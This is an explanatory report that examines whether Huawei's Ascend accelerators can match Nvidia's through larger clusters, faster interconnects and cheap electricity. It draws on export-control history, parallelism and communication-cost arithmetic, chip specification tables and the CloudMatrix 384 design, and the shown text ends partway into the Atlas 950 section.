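# Whether China can offset weaker AI chips with scale, clustering and cheap energy

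## The substitution claim and the parts of an AI cluster

AI companies train and run their models on accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic these models use, and link thousands of them into clusters. US export rules keep Nvidia's best accelerators out of China, and the ones Chinese companies can make are slower. The leading Chinese line is Huawei's Ascend. Huawei tries to make up for the slower chips by connecting many more of them through a fast network, even though the resulting system uses more electricity. How much the export rules can hold back Chinese AI depends largely on how well this works, and people who have studied the same chips disagree about that.

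### Who makes the claim, and who disputes it

The strongest form of the claim is that China can do without the world's best chip factories by using more chips. The argument is that a slow chip does the same arithmetic as a fast one but takes longer. Developers can divide the work of an AI model among many chips, so enough slow ones will finish as soon as a few fast ones, provided the network between them does not slow them down. The argument also relies on Huawei's three decades of experience in building networks and on China having the electricity to run the extra hardware.

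Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder and chief executive, came close to saying all of this in a June 2025 interview with People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party. In the English version, Global Times' *The more open the country, the more it will drive our progress* (2025), Ren conceded that Huawei's single chips lag American ones by a generation, but said that with "superposition" (stacking several pieces of silicon together) and clustering, "computational results can match the most advanced global standards". Ren also said that ample power is critical for AI and that China excels at power generation and transmission. In the bilingual text, People's Daily's *The More Open a Country Is* (2025), Ren makes a much weaker claim earlier in the interview, saying that clustering makes the results practical (实用).

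Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has based a product plan on this argument. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote to customers, Xu (2025) said that mainland China would lag for a relatively long time in process nodes, or generations of chipmaking technology, so Huawei would build very large systems with the nodes available to it. A year later Huawei (2026) announced an architecture meant to make a million processors work as one computer, and said that it was already deploying a cluster of 256,000 cards. At a press meeting that month, recorded by the Chinese business site Huxiu in *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026), Xu repeated that domestic manufacturing still constrains the chips and claimed world leadership in connecting them. Other Chinese chip designers are also moving toward large systems. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026)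 quotes a senior executive of Moore Threads who compares such a machine to an orchestra.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the competitor Nvidia, also lent the claim some support when he said in 2025 that "China is right behind us. We're very, very close." Blablová and Rahman (2025) quote and dispute the remark in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huang was speaking of Chinese progress in general, not of clustering, and Nvidia had money at stake. He had lobbied President Trump to let it resume sales to China, warning of a loss of 5.5 billion dollars. Ren and Xu also have a financial interest, since they have accelerators to sell. All three could still be right, but their statements are weak evidence until someone checks them against actual machines.

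*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire, is the most direct reply to the substitution claim. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, published it in December 2025. McGuire multiplies the performance of each chip by the number of chips and finds Huawei far behind Nvidia on both counts. According to the two companies' own roadmaps, the best American chip was then about five times as powerful as the best Chinese one, and would be seventeen times as powerful in the second half of 2027. Even on generous assumptions, Huawei's total output of computing power is a few percent of Nvidia's. McGuire wrote to defend the export controls, which the Trump administration had just decided to loosen, but accepts the argument about electricity and lists power generation among the fields in which China equals or surpasses the United States.

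Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, reached a similar figure for output in 2026 but judged the engineering more favorably. It says large systems are arguably where Huawei competes best with Nvidia, and thinks they could narrow the gap in realized performance, but it finds too few results from production use to assume that they close it.

The two camps mostly measure different things. Ren and Xu talk about what one cluster can do, while McGuire and Epoch AI mainly count what a country can produce. Xu has since conceded a good deal about production, saying in the September 2026 meeting that Huawei ships every chip it can make, that supply matters more to its future than persuasion does, and that global supply of AI chips will catch up with demand around 2029, perhaps somewhat later in China.

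### Why China's chips are weaker

The US government first targeted Huawei, barring it from acquiring advanced components in 2019 (Lim, 2025, *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*). In 2020 it cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that had made the first Ascend 910 and that makes Nvidia's chips. In October 2022 it banned the export to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, which was released in 2020. The rules limit arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, and a chip that exceeds either limit is banned. Nvidia designed slower models to fit under the limits. These rules on finished chips are why Chinese developers need Chinese chips, but they do not make those chips any worse.

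The chips are worse because China has lost access to foreign factories, tools and memory. The United States and its allies restrict the sale to China of advanced chipmaking equipment, especially the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on silicon, nearly all of which come from the Dutch firm ASML. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer on which Huawei depends, has to print its finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower, more expensive and riskier. Its best process in mass production is 7 nm-class and fits about half as many transistors into a square millimeter as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. In December 2024 the US government extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Chinese HBM is two generations behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI, and its makers have only begun to produce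 it in quantity. Huawei has partly compensated with stockpiles and with components that reached it in breach of the rules, so its recent Ascend chips are better evidence of what it can design than of what China can manufacture.

### From die to data center

The logic die, a single piece of silicon of at most about 850 square millimeters, does the arithmetic. Its speed depends on how many arithmetic units fit on it, how fast they run and how steadily data arrive. A coarser process node fits fewer units in the same area. The die has little room for storage, and a large model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) fill many gigabytes, so they sit in HBM, which is made of stacked memory dies. The logic and memory sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with thousands of fine, short wires. Together they form the package, which is what people usually mean by "chip". Nvidia's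 Blackwell package holds two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

Substitution can begin inside the package, where a designer who cannot get denser silicon can use more of it, with larger dies or more dies on each interposer. Epoch AI expects most of Huawei's planned gains up to 2028 to come this way, since the process node will hardly change. But a larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and a package with more parts wastes more good ones when assembly fails.

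Packages go into servers, and servers go into racks, which are cabinets that supply power and cooling. The interconnect, meaning the links and switches between chips, determines to what extent the chips can work together. Inside a rack, copper cables carry a lot of data cheaply, but Xu says they can connect two cabinets at most. Optical links reach further but have been less reliable. Nvidia therefore packs 72 chips into one rack and joins them with copper. Each chip in a Blackwell rack can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others in its rack but only 100 to chips outside it. The group of chips that shares the fastest network is called the scale-up domain. Huawei uses optical links to extend this domain across many racks, as in its CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 chips. Slower networks connect these domains into a cluster.

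The data center houses these parts, distributes power from the grid to them, and removes the heat that the chips produce. The power available at the site limits the size of a cluster, and a better network can't remove that limit. At the September 2026 meeting, Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, gave two reasons for building clusters of about 200,000 to 256,000 chips. He said that their combined memory suits the models Chinese laboratories want to train, and that 200,000 is a fairly conservative number given how much power the grid can deliver to a single campus. So a country with abundant electricity may still be unable to bring enough of it to one site.

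### How training, prefill and decode load the hardware

Training adjusts a model's parameters over many small steps. Each chip works on a share of the data or of the model, and the chips must exchange results before the next step can begin, so a slow link or a broken chip can hold up thousands of others. Training needs fast arithmetic, fast memory and a fast interconnect for weeks or months at a time.

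Running a trained model has two stages. In prefill the model reads the prompt, and in decode it writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model with 100 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, running on Huawei's Ascend 950DT illustrates how the stages differ. On paper, the chip performs 1 PFLOPS (a quadrillion operations per second) in the 8-bit format FP8 and reads 4 terabytes of memory per second. Each token requires roughly two operations per parameter, so a 10,000-token prompt takes about two seconds of computation at full speed. Reading the parameters, which the chip does once for the entire prompt, takes only 25 milliseconds, so prefill is limited by computing speed. In decode, the chip must read all the parameters again to write a single token. That also takes 25 milliseconds, but the computation takes only 0.2 milliseconds, so decode is limited by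 memory speed. Operators can make decode more efficient by using each reading of the parameters to serve many users, though the chip must also read a separate record of each user's conversation, called the KV cache.

Huawei has built this difference into its products. The Ascend 950PR, for prefill, has the same logic die as the 950DT but cheaper memory with less than half the bandwidth. Xu says the two chips serve customers with different needs. Epoch AI argues that Huawei had too little HBM for all its chips and kept it for the work that needs it most. Both explanations can be true, and a shortage of HBM would also explain why the prefill version came out first.

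### Three claims in one

The substitution claim bundles together three statements that can be true or false independently of one another: that a cluster of weak chips can match a cluster of strong ones, that cheap power can cover the extra energy, and that China can get enough weak chips. What connects them is a number, the count of weak chips that replaces a given count of strong ones:

weak chips needed = strong chips × (peak speed of strong ÷ peak speed of weak) × (utilization of strong ÷ utilization of weak)

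The number of Huawei Ascend 950 chips needed to match a rack of 72 Nvidia B300s depends on the workload and on utilization, the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on real work. The B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS in the 4-bit format FP4 and the Ascend 950 reaches 2, so at equal utilization, matching the rack takes 486 Huawei chips. If the larger system loses more time to communication and achieves only two-thirds of Nvidia's utilization, it takes 729. Decode depends more on memory bandwidth, which is 8 terabytes per second for the B300 and 4 for the Ascend 950, so 144 chips might be enough.

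Engineering theory is the starting point for judging whether weak clusters can match strong ones. It can show when adding chips stops helping, but not how a particular machine behaves. Published specifications give peak speeds as the manufacturer states them, but often omit the figures that matter most in a large system. Huawei, for example, does not publish its bisection bandwidth, the capacity between two halves of the network, and without it Epoch AI could not judge how competitive the design is. Utilization has to be measured, and each result applies only to the model and conditions the tester chose. A finished training run proves that a cluster can do the job, but seldom shows how many attempts it took or what they cost.

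The energy question depends on the power each system draws, multiplied by the number of chips from the formula. Cost accounts can show how large a share of the bill electricity is, but they rely on assumed chip prices. National power statistics can show that China has spare energy, but not that it reaches a given site, which was Liao's concern.

A teardown identifies who made the dies and memory in a particular chip. Supply models estimate the number of chips per year from factory capacity, but they have to guess at yields and smuggling volumes, which nobody publishes. Counts of total compute and projections to 2030 depend on the same guesses. These figures are still useful for comparing a claimed cluster with the total chip supply. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei will make about 320,000 of its 950DT training chips in 2026. One cluster of 256,000 would use four-fifths of them, leaving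 few for anyone else even if it worked exactly as Huawei promises.

Chip purchases are evidence on all three questions, because buyers know things about performance and cost that outsiders do not, but they are hard to interpret while governments restrict what buyers can choose. Xu said in September 2026 that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, based on the sales Huawei can count. Because Nvidia's best chips are under embargo, that lead is weak evidence of which chips Chinese laboratories would prefer.

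## When many slow chips can do the work of a few fast ones

A cluster's effective speed is its number of chips times the peak speed of each chip times utilization. Utilization falls as a cluster grows, because the chips spend more time exchanging data and waiting for one another. If it stayed the same at any size, weak chips could replace strong ones at a fixed rate, and whether China could make up for weaker chips with more of them would depend only on its supply of chips and electricity.

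The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator of 2025, has a peak speed of 0.752 PFLOPS in the 16-bit format FP16, compared with 2.25 for Nvidia's B200. At equal utilization, three 910Cs match one B200. If the B200s run at 40 percent of their peak and the more numerous 910Cs run at only 30 percent, it takes four 910Cs to match each B200.

Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, measured how much efficiency Nvidia chips lose as more of them train a model together. They used a model with 7 billion parameters. When they kept the work per chip constant, going from 128 to 2,048 H100s cut each chip's speed by 37 percent but its power draw by only 6 percent, because a waiting chip uses nearly as much electricity as a busy one. They then divided a fixed amount of work among more chips. Utilization fell from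 40 percent with 16 chips to less than 15 percent with 256, so sixteen times the hardware gave less than six times the speed.

The same experiments show that a slower chip can waste less of its speed. On an identical workload, Nvidia's older A100 reached 60 percent utilization and the H100 only 41 percent. On paper, the H100 does arithmetic more than three times as fast as the A100, but its memory and links are only about 50 percent faster, so it spends more time waiting for data. In practice, it was a little over twice as fast. This is encouraging for Huawei, but both chips ran Nvidia's software, and the study did not compare a large A100 cluster with a small H100 cluster of equal total speed.

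### Four ways to divide a model

In each training step, a model processes a batch of text, often millions of tokens, and the chips compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment to each parameter that would improve the model's predictions. The chips then adjust the parameters and move on to the next batch. Engineers can divide this work among chips in four ways, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) derive how much network communication each requires in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*.

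In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The copies produce different gradients, which must be added together so that every copy makes the same adjustment. Each copy receives about two numbers per parameter at every step. This is a lot of data, but the chips can send much of it while they are still computing. A common variant, which Fernandez and colleagues used, saves memory by also dividing the parameters among the chips. The chips then have to collect each layer's parameters from one another before using them, which delays computation more.

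Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips. A layer consists mainly of large tables of parameters, called matrices, and each chip holds a piece of every matrix. Each chip can compute only part of a result, so the chips have to add their parts together before the computation can continue. This happens in every layer, both when the model makes its predictions and when the chips work backward to find the gradient. A model with 100 layers therefore needs hundreds of exchanges per step, and the chips can do little else during each one. For this reason, engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within the fastest network they have.

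Pipeline parallelism works like an assembly line, with each group of chips holding a successive set of the model's layers. Traffic between groups is light because each handover sends only one list of roughly 10,000 numbers per token. But the last group sits idle until the first tokens reach it. To reduce this idle time, engineers cut the batch into pieces and feed them in one after another. With p groups and m pieces, the idle share is (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m). Eight groups are idle 47 percent of the time with eight pieces, but only 10 percent with 64. Newer schedules can fill the gaps with parts of the gradient calculation that can be postponed, but they use more memory.

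Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and send each token to a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so in every layer each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results must travel back. The messages are small, but any chip may have to send them to any other, and a chip whose expert receives many tokens can keep the rest waiting.

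Large training runs combine these methods because splitting the work along several dimensions takes less communication than splitting it more finely along one. At 2,048 chips, Fernandez and colleagues raised throughput by 53 percent by adding tensor parallelism to the data-parallel setup that had scaled poorly. So part of the loss from adding chips is a software problem. But replacing each strong chip with three weak ones still requires splitting the work more finely with at least one of the four methods.

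### The cost of adding up results

The operation that sums gradients is called an all-reduce: every chip contributes a list of numbers, and every chip ends up with the total. One standard way to do it is to arrange N chips in a ring and cut each list into N pieces. In the first N − 1 steps, each chip passes a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. Each chip then holds one finished piece. In another N − 1 steps the finished pieces travel around the ring until every chip has all of them. Since each step moves one Nth of the list,

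time ≈ 2(N − 1)/N × message size ÷ link bandwidth

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that no other arrangement can move less data if the chips do the adding themselves. Switches that add numbers in transit can roughly halve the traffic that reaches the chips.

A model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes per gradient value, has 20 gigabytes of gradients to combine at each training step. For 72 B200s in one rack, with links of 900 gigabytes per second, an all-reduce of that size takes 44 milliseconds. Matching their peak computing speed requires 216 of the 910Cs, whose all-reduce takes 100 milliseconds over links of 400 gigabytes per second. With a batch of 4 million tokens and 40 percent utilization, either cluster computes for about 3.7 seconds per step, so the difference hardly matters. With a batch a tenth that size, computing takes 0.37 seconds, and the all-reduce would add 27 percent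 to each step on the 910Cs and 12 percent on the B200s, unless the chips computed and communicated at the same time.

The number of chips nearly cancels out of the formula. Each chip has to receive almost twice the full list however little arithmetic it does, so under pure data parallelism a chip with a third of the B200's speed still needs links as fast as the B200's. Engineers can get around this by letting three weak chips share one copy of the model, as if they were a single strong chip, but the three then exchange more data with each other.

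The formula also leaves out the delay of each step, which adds up in large rings. If each step takes at least one microsecond, an all-reduce takes at least 4 milliseconds in a ring of 2,048 chips and 12 in a ring of 6,144, however small the message. Fernandez and colleagues found that these delays soon dominated the ring operations in their tests. Summing along a branching tree takes fewer steps and scaled much better, but Nvidia's communication library offered it only for the plain all-reduce, not for the operations needed when parameters are divided among chips.

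### Keeping a chip supplied with data

Memory can slow a chip down just as the network can. Earlier, we compared computing time with memory-reading time to tell prefill from decode. Engineers call this comparison the roofline model. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind researchers' 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that a chip can usually compute and read memory at the same time, so the longer of the two times roughly determines how long a task takes.

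A chip therefore reaches its full speed only on tasks with enough operations per byte. The threshold is the chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. In FP16, it is 235 operations per byte for the 910C, which has 3.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and 281 for the B200, which has 8. imec's *What is your GPU* gives 280 for the B200. The 910C thus has slightly more bandwidth relative to its peak speed than the B200, which makes it slightly easier to keep busy. Nvidia's threshold stayed about the same from the H100 to Blackwell in most number formats, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*.

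A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, and the chip performs two operations with it for each token, so every token adds one operation per byte. To reach its threshold, a 910C therefore has to process about 235 tokens each time it reads the parameters, and a B200 about 281. Training and prefill supply thousands of tokens at once, but in decode, a 910C serving a single user would use less than half a percent of its arithmetic speed.

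Where memory bandwidth is the limit, as in decode, two and a half 910Cs are enough to replace a B200, instead of three.

The links between chips have a threshold too. Inside its scale-up domain, the 910C performs 1,880 operations in the time it takes to send one byte, and the B200 performs 2,500, so the weaker chip again has the better balance. But it takes more 910Cs to do the same work. If three times as many chips share a matrix multiplication, each does a third of the arithmetic but still handles about half as much traffic, for the same reason that small cubes have more surface relative to their volume than large ones. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, it takes about 3.4 of the 910Cs to match one B200 when the links are the bottleneck.

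That figure holds only while both groups stay inside their scale-up domains. A B200's domain contains 72 chips, and when sending data outside it, the chip could perform 22,500 operations in the time it takes to send a byte. The 910Cs needed to replace a full rack of B200s still fit comfortably within one CloudMatrix, which holds 384 chips. This is the best theoretical argument for Huawei's design, though Epoch AI points out that the company's planned 8,192-chip domains will not offer the same bandwidth between distant chips as between neighbors.

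### Latency, batch size and failures

When bandwidth is short, extra chips are less useful but still add some computing power. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization then to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Under the fourth-root rule, tripling the number of chips lowers utilization from 40 percent to about 30 percent, as in the example at the start of this section.

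Latency, the delay before even the smallest message arrives, limits how much speed extra chips can add. A message between two chips takes at least about a microsecond on a fast network, and an all-reduce among eight chips in one server takes about 10 microseconds. A matrix multiplication on an A100 takes at least 4.5 microseconds, however small the matrices are. These delays don't matter when each multiplication lasts a millisecond or more, as it normally does in training. But if engineers divide the work so finely that the delays take up most of the time, further chips add no speed, because the layers of a model still have to run one after another, and so do the training steps.

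Using larger batches is one way to give more chips enough work. A larger batch produces a more accurate gradient, so training can use fewer, bigger steps. This works up to the critical batch size, beyond which extra tokens improve the gradient very little. A batch of 4 million tokens split among 10,000 chips gives each chip 400 tokens, well above the 235 that a 910C needs. Split among 30,000 chips, the same batch gives each only 133, so the chips would have to share copies of the model and exchange more data.

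Failures also become more frequent as a cluster gains parts. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip and the parts attached to it fail once in five years on average, that a single failure stops the training run, and that each stop wastes 20 minutes in lost work and restarting. A cluster of 10,000 chips would then stop every 4.4 hours and lose about 7 percent of its time, while a cluster of 30,000 would stop every 88 minutes and lose 19 percent. If it took three weak chips to match one strong chip before counting these failures, it would take 3.4 after counting them. Spare chips and more frequent saving can reduce the loss, but Epoch AI expects systems with many switches, ports and optical modules to fail more often than a rack of 72 chips, though it gives no rates. Without measured rates for Huawei's systems, nobody can say how large the loss is.

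### How large a training run can get

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated training runs under limits on data movement, in work Epoch AI published in November 2024. For each size of training run, the simulation searches for the smallest cluster that can finish in three months and the best mix of the four kinds of parallelism. With H100s, utilization began to drop markedly at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly a hundred times the largest run up to then. At around 2 × 10³¹ operations, latency prevented any number of chips from finishing in time.

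In the simulation, the A100, with about a third of the H100's arithmetic speed, reached 3 × 10²⁸ operations before its utilization dropped, slightly more than the H100. For mixture-of-experts models it reached nearly three times as far. A slower chip needs a larger cluster for the same run, but that cluster doesn't necessarily scale worse, because scaling depends on the balance between arithmetic speed and bandwidth. If engineers could join any number of H100s at the speed of Nvidia's in-rack links, utilization wouldn't drop until 4 × 10²⁹ operations, twenty times later. Huawei is attempting something similar with its optical domains.

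The simulation is deliberately optimistic. It ignores failures, assumes that experts always receive equal shares of the tokens, and lets the model grow with the cluster. It can therefore show good utilization on clusters far larger than the 2,048 chips at which Fernandez and colleagues were already losing a third of their speed. Their 7-billion-parameter model gave each chip too little to do. The simulation's results also depend heavily on how fast the critical batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it rises with the sixth root of the computation in the run. A fit by the Chinese developer DeepSeek suggested roughly the cube root, and using that in the simulation moved the point at which utilization drops from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ operations, a run far too large for anyone to attempt.

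Later measurements fall between the two. *Power Lines* (2025) finds that the critical batch size follows a power law in the number of training tokens, and cites an earlier fit with an exponent of 0.47. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) derives a square-root rule from the way the critical size can grow during a run, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) uses a different method and reaches results consistent with the earlier work. Since the efficient number of training tokens grows with about the square root of the computation, a critical batch size that grows with the square root of tokens grows with about the fourth root of computation. That is faster than the 2024 baseline, which was probably too pessimistic.

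Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* has since used the faster growth to model a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, more than twice the size at which utilization starts to drop in the older model. It spreads the run over 23 American sites on a 4,800-kilometer fiber network. With a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, each step takes nearly five seconds, and the sites need only about 0.22 seconds to exchange gradients, so the distance slows training by at most 5 percent. But the calculation assumes 30 percent utilization inside each site, which would be the hardest part for a cluster of weak chips to achieve.

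Chinese clusters are far below these limits. If the 256,000-card cluster that Huawei is deploying consisted of Ascend 950DTs and ran for three months at 30 percent utilization in FP8, it would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the 2024 threshold. Failures, immature software and a shortage of chips are all likely to hold back such a cluster long before the fundamental limits on data movement do.

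### Which workloads suit weak chips

Weak chips do best when the work splits into many pieces that seldom depend on one another. Prefill is one example, since an operator can send different prompts to different groups of chips. Another is generating practice answers and synthetic data for training. This work takes up a growing share of computation, and Epoch AI describes it as easier to divide than ordinary training. A laboratory can run many separate copies of a model to do it, and a broken chip stops only one copy.

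Serving a mixture-of-experts model to many users also suits large groups of slower chips, even though the chips have to communicate constantly. Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE has 256 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, so each expert processes one token in 32 on average. To give every expert the 235 tokens that keep a 910C busy, an operator has to process about 7,500 tokens at once. In decode each user contributes one token at a time, so the operator needs about 7,500 simultaneous users, each with a conversation record that takes up memory. Even with fast chips, an operator would have to spread such a service over many of them, which engineers call wide expert parallelism. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that uses 320 dies, with one expert on each. The messages between chips are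 so small that how many a chip can send per second matters more than the bandwidth of its links, so the 910C's slower links do less harm.

Weak chips are poorly suited to very large training runs, because adding chips makes stoppages more frequent and brings the job closer to the limits of batch size and latency.

Fast answers to a single user are harder still, because no other users' requests fill the idle arithmetic units. In the earlier example, an Ascend 950DT takes 25 milliseconds per token to read a model with 100 billion one-byte parameters. Eight chips that share the model read it in 3.1 milliseconds. But if the model has 100 layers and needs two all-reduces of 10 microseconds in each, communication adds 2 milliseconds, for a total of 5.1. With 64 chips, the reading time falls to 0.4 milliseconds and the total to 2.4, so eight times the hardware roughly doubles the speed, and adding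 more chips can't bring the total below 2 milliseconds. Chips with twice the memory bandwidth have the same limit, but half as many are needed to reach a given speed, which makes it easier to keep them all on a short, fast network.

Operators can trade speed for efficiency by having more users share each reading of the parameters. In tests by Zuo and colleagues, each chip in a CloudMatrix generated 1,943 tokens per second when users could wait up to 50 milliseconds per token, but only 538 when the limit was 15.

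## Published specifications of Huawei and Nvidia systems

Huawei and Nvidia both publish a peak speed for each chip, which is how fast its arithmetic units would run if data always reached them in time. Peak speed depends on the number format, and it usually doubles each time the format halves in length, because a circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers is smaller than one that multiplies 16-bit numbers. Nvidia also often advertises "sparse" speeds, which are twice as high but apply only when half of the parameters are zero and the chip can skip them. A fair comparison uses the same format for both chips and "dense" speeds, which assume that the chip skips nothing.

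### Chip against chip

The table lists dense peak speeds in PFLOPS. The speeds for the newer Ascend chips come from Xu's 2025 keynote, and the memory figures come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. The Rubin figures come from Nvidia's specifications for the Vera Rubin NVL72, the rack that succeeds Blackwell. The 910C has no FP8 mode but can compute with 8-bit integers (INT8). Efficiency figures from Zuo and colleagues imply an INT8 peak of about 1.5 PFLOPS.

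| Chip | Available | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.75 | 1.5 (INT8) | none | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | not given | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | not given | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | not given | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | late 2028 | not given | 4 | 8 | 288 | 14.4 |
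| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2 | none | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B200 | late 2024 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 192 | 8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 19.2 |

The Ascend 950DT has about a seventh of the B300's speed in FP4, a little over a fifth of its speed in FP8, and half its memory and memory bandwidth. The gap is wider in FP4 than in FP8 because the B300 does three times as many operations in FP4 as in FP8, while most chips do only twice as many. The extra speed helps only with work that can be done at 4-bit precision.

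The H100 is a closer match for the 950DT, which has half the H100's FP8 speed, about a fifth more memory bandwidth and 80 percent more memory. Epoch AI concludes from the arithmetic that Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by four years.

Nvidia's Rubin is nearly four times as fast as its B200 in FP8 and FP4, but less than twice as fast in FP16, and its memory bandwidth is 2.4 times as high. To reach its FP8 peak, Rubin must perform about 910 operations for every byte it reads, compared with 250 for the 950DT. When memory bandwidth limits both chips, as it often does in decode, Rubin's advantage over the 950DT therefore shrinks from 17.5-fold to less than fivefold.

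Figures for chips that have not yet shipped can change. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives Rubin 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, but Nvidia now lists 19.2. Nvidia has also lowered the specified speed of Rubin's links by about a sixth. Huawei's plans are even less settled. Xu said the Ascend 960 would have twice the memory bandwidth of the 950, which would be 8 terabytes per second, but Forrester lists 9.6.

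### Why the Ascend 950 does less arithmetic than the 910C

The 950 is slower than its predecessor, the 910C, in 8-bit arithmetic, at 1 PFLOPS compared with 1.5. It is probably slower in FP16 too. Xu's keynote gave no FP16 speed, but if FP16 runs at half the 8-bit speed, as is usual, the 950 reaches 0.5 PFLOPS and the 910C reaches 0.75.

The 950 is slower than the 910C because it contains less silicon. A 910C package holds two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and a 950 package holds two of about 400. Per square millimeter, the 950 does about 10 percent more 8-bit arithmetic. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to get more working dies from a less mature process. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies drops exponentially with die area. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square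 centimeter, 26 percent of the larger dies would work and 45 percent of the smaller ones, so a wafer of the smaller dies would yield about 1.7 times as much usable silicon.

The 950 will still be faster than the 910C for some customers. A developer who trains in FP16 on the 910C gets 0.75 PFLOPS, and can get 1 PFLOPS on the 950 by switching to FP8, or 2 PFLOPS if they can use FP4. The 950's links between chips are 2.5 times as fast as the 910C's. It can also fetch memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512, which wastes less bandwidth when the data are scattered.

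Xu also said that each new chip would have twice the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, but the 950 series falls short of that. The 950DT has 25 percent more bandwidth than the 910C, and the 950PR, which uses cheaper memory, has half as much as the 910C.

### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's case for large systems rests mainly on the CloudMatrix 384, which uses the 910C. Xu said in September 2025 that Huawei had deployed more than 300 of the machines it is built on. A year later the number had passed 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At full size, 1,000 machines would contain about 384,000 chips, so the system is widely used.

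The system fills 16 racks. Twelve hold the accelerators, 32 to a rack, and four communication racks hold only switches. The basic unit is a server with eight accelerators, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. Each switch chip in a server belongs to a separate network plane, and each plane has 16 more switch chips in the communication racks. The server's chip has one link to each of the 16 in its plane, and each of those has 48 ports, one for every server. Every message between servers therefore goes from the sending server to a communication rack and then to the receiving server.

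Zuo and colleagues describe this network as non-blocking, meaning all the chips can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever chips receive it. They report that sending data between servers, rather than within one, reduces bandwidth by less than 3 percent and adds less than a microsecond of delay. It therefore hardly matters to a programmer which of the 384 chips hold which part of a model.

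Based on the layout that Zuo and colleagues describe, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 contains 448 switch chips, more than its 384 accelerators. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) count 6,912 optical transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back, or 18 for each accelerator. Most of them serve the scale-up network. Nvidia announced a similar machine in 2022, with 256 H100s and two tiers of switches, but never put it into production. Patel and colleagues say that its optics and second network tier made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

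On paper, the CloudMatrix 384 outperforms the GB200 NVL72, the rack Nvidia was selling when Huawei's system appeared. It delivers about 300 PFLOPS in BF16, a 16-bit format that runs at the same speed as FP16, compared with 180 for the Nvidia rack. Patel and colleagues also report that it has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. Its 384 chips have 128 gigabytes of memory each, or about 49 terabytes in total, while Nvidia's 72 chips have 192 gigabytes each, or about 14 terabytes. Huawei's system uses 5.3 times as many chips to deliver 1.7 times the BF16 performance, and it draws about four times the power.

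The CloudMatrix's lead depends on the number format. It keeps roughly the same lead with 8-bit numbers, but the 910C gains nothing from 4-bit arithmetic, so the CloudMatrix stays at about 580 PFLOPS while the Nvidia rack reaches 720 in FP4. The CloudMatrix also uses 16 racks, while the Nvidia system uses one. Sixteen Nvidia racks would have nearly ten times the CloudMatrix's BF16 speed, though they would form 16 separate domains with much slower links between them.

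### The layered network of the Atlas 950

A CloudMatrix can't grow much in its present form, because each second-tier switch chip has 48 ports and the system already has 48 servers. Adding servers would require either switches with more ports or a third tier of switches, and both options would need many more transceivers. Huawei has given up the non-blocking network in the Atlas 950, which joins up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips.

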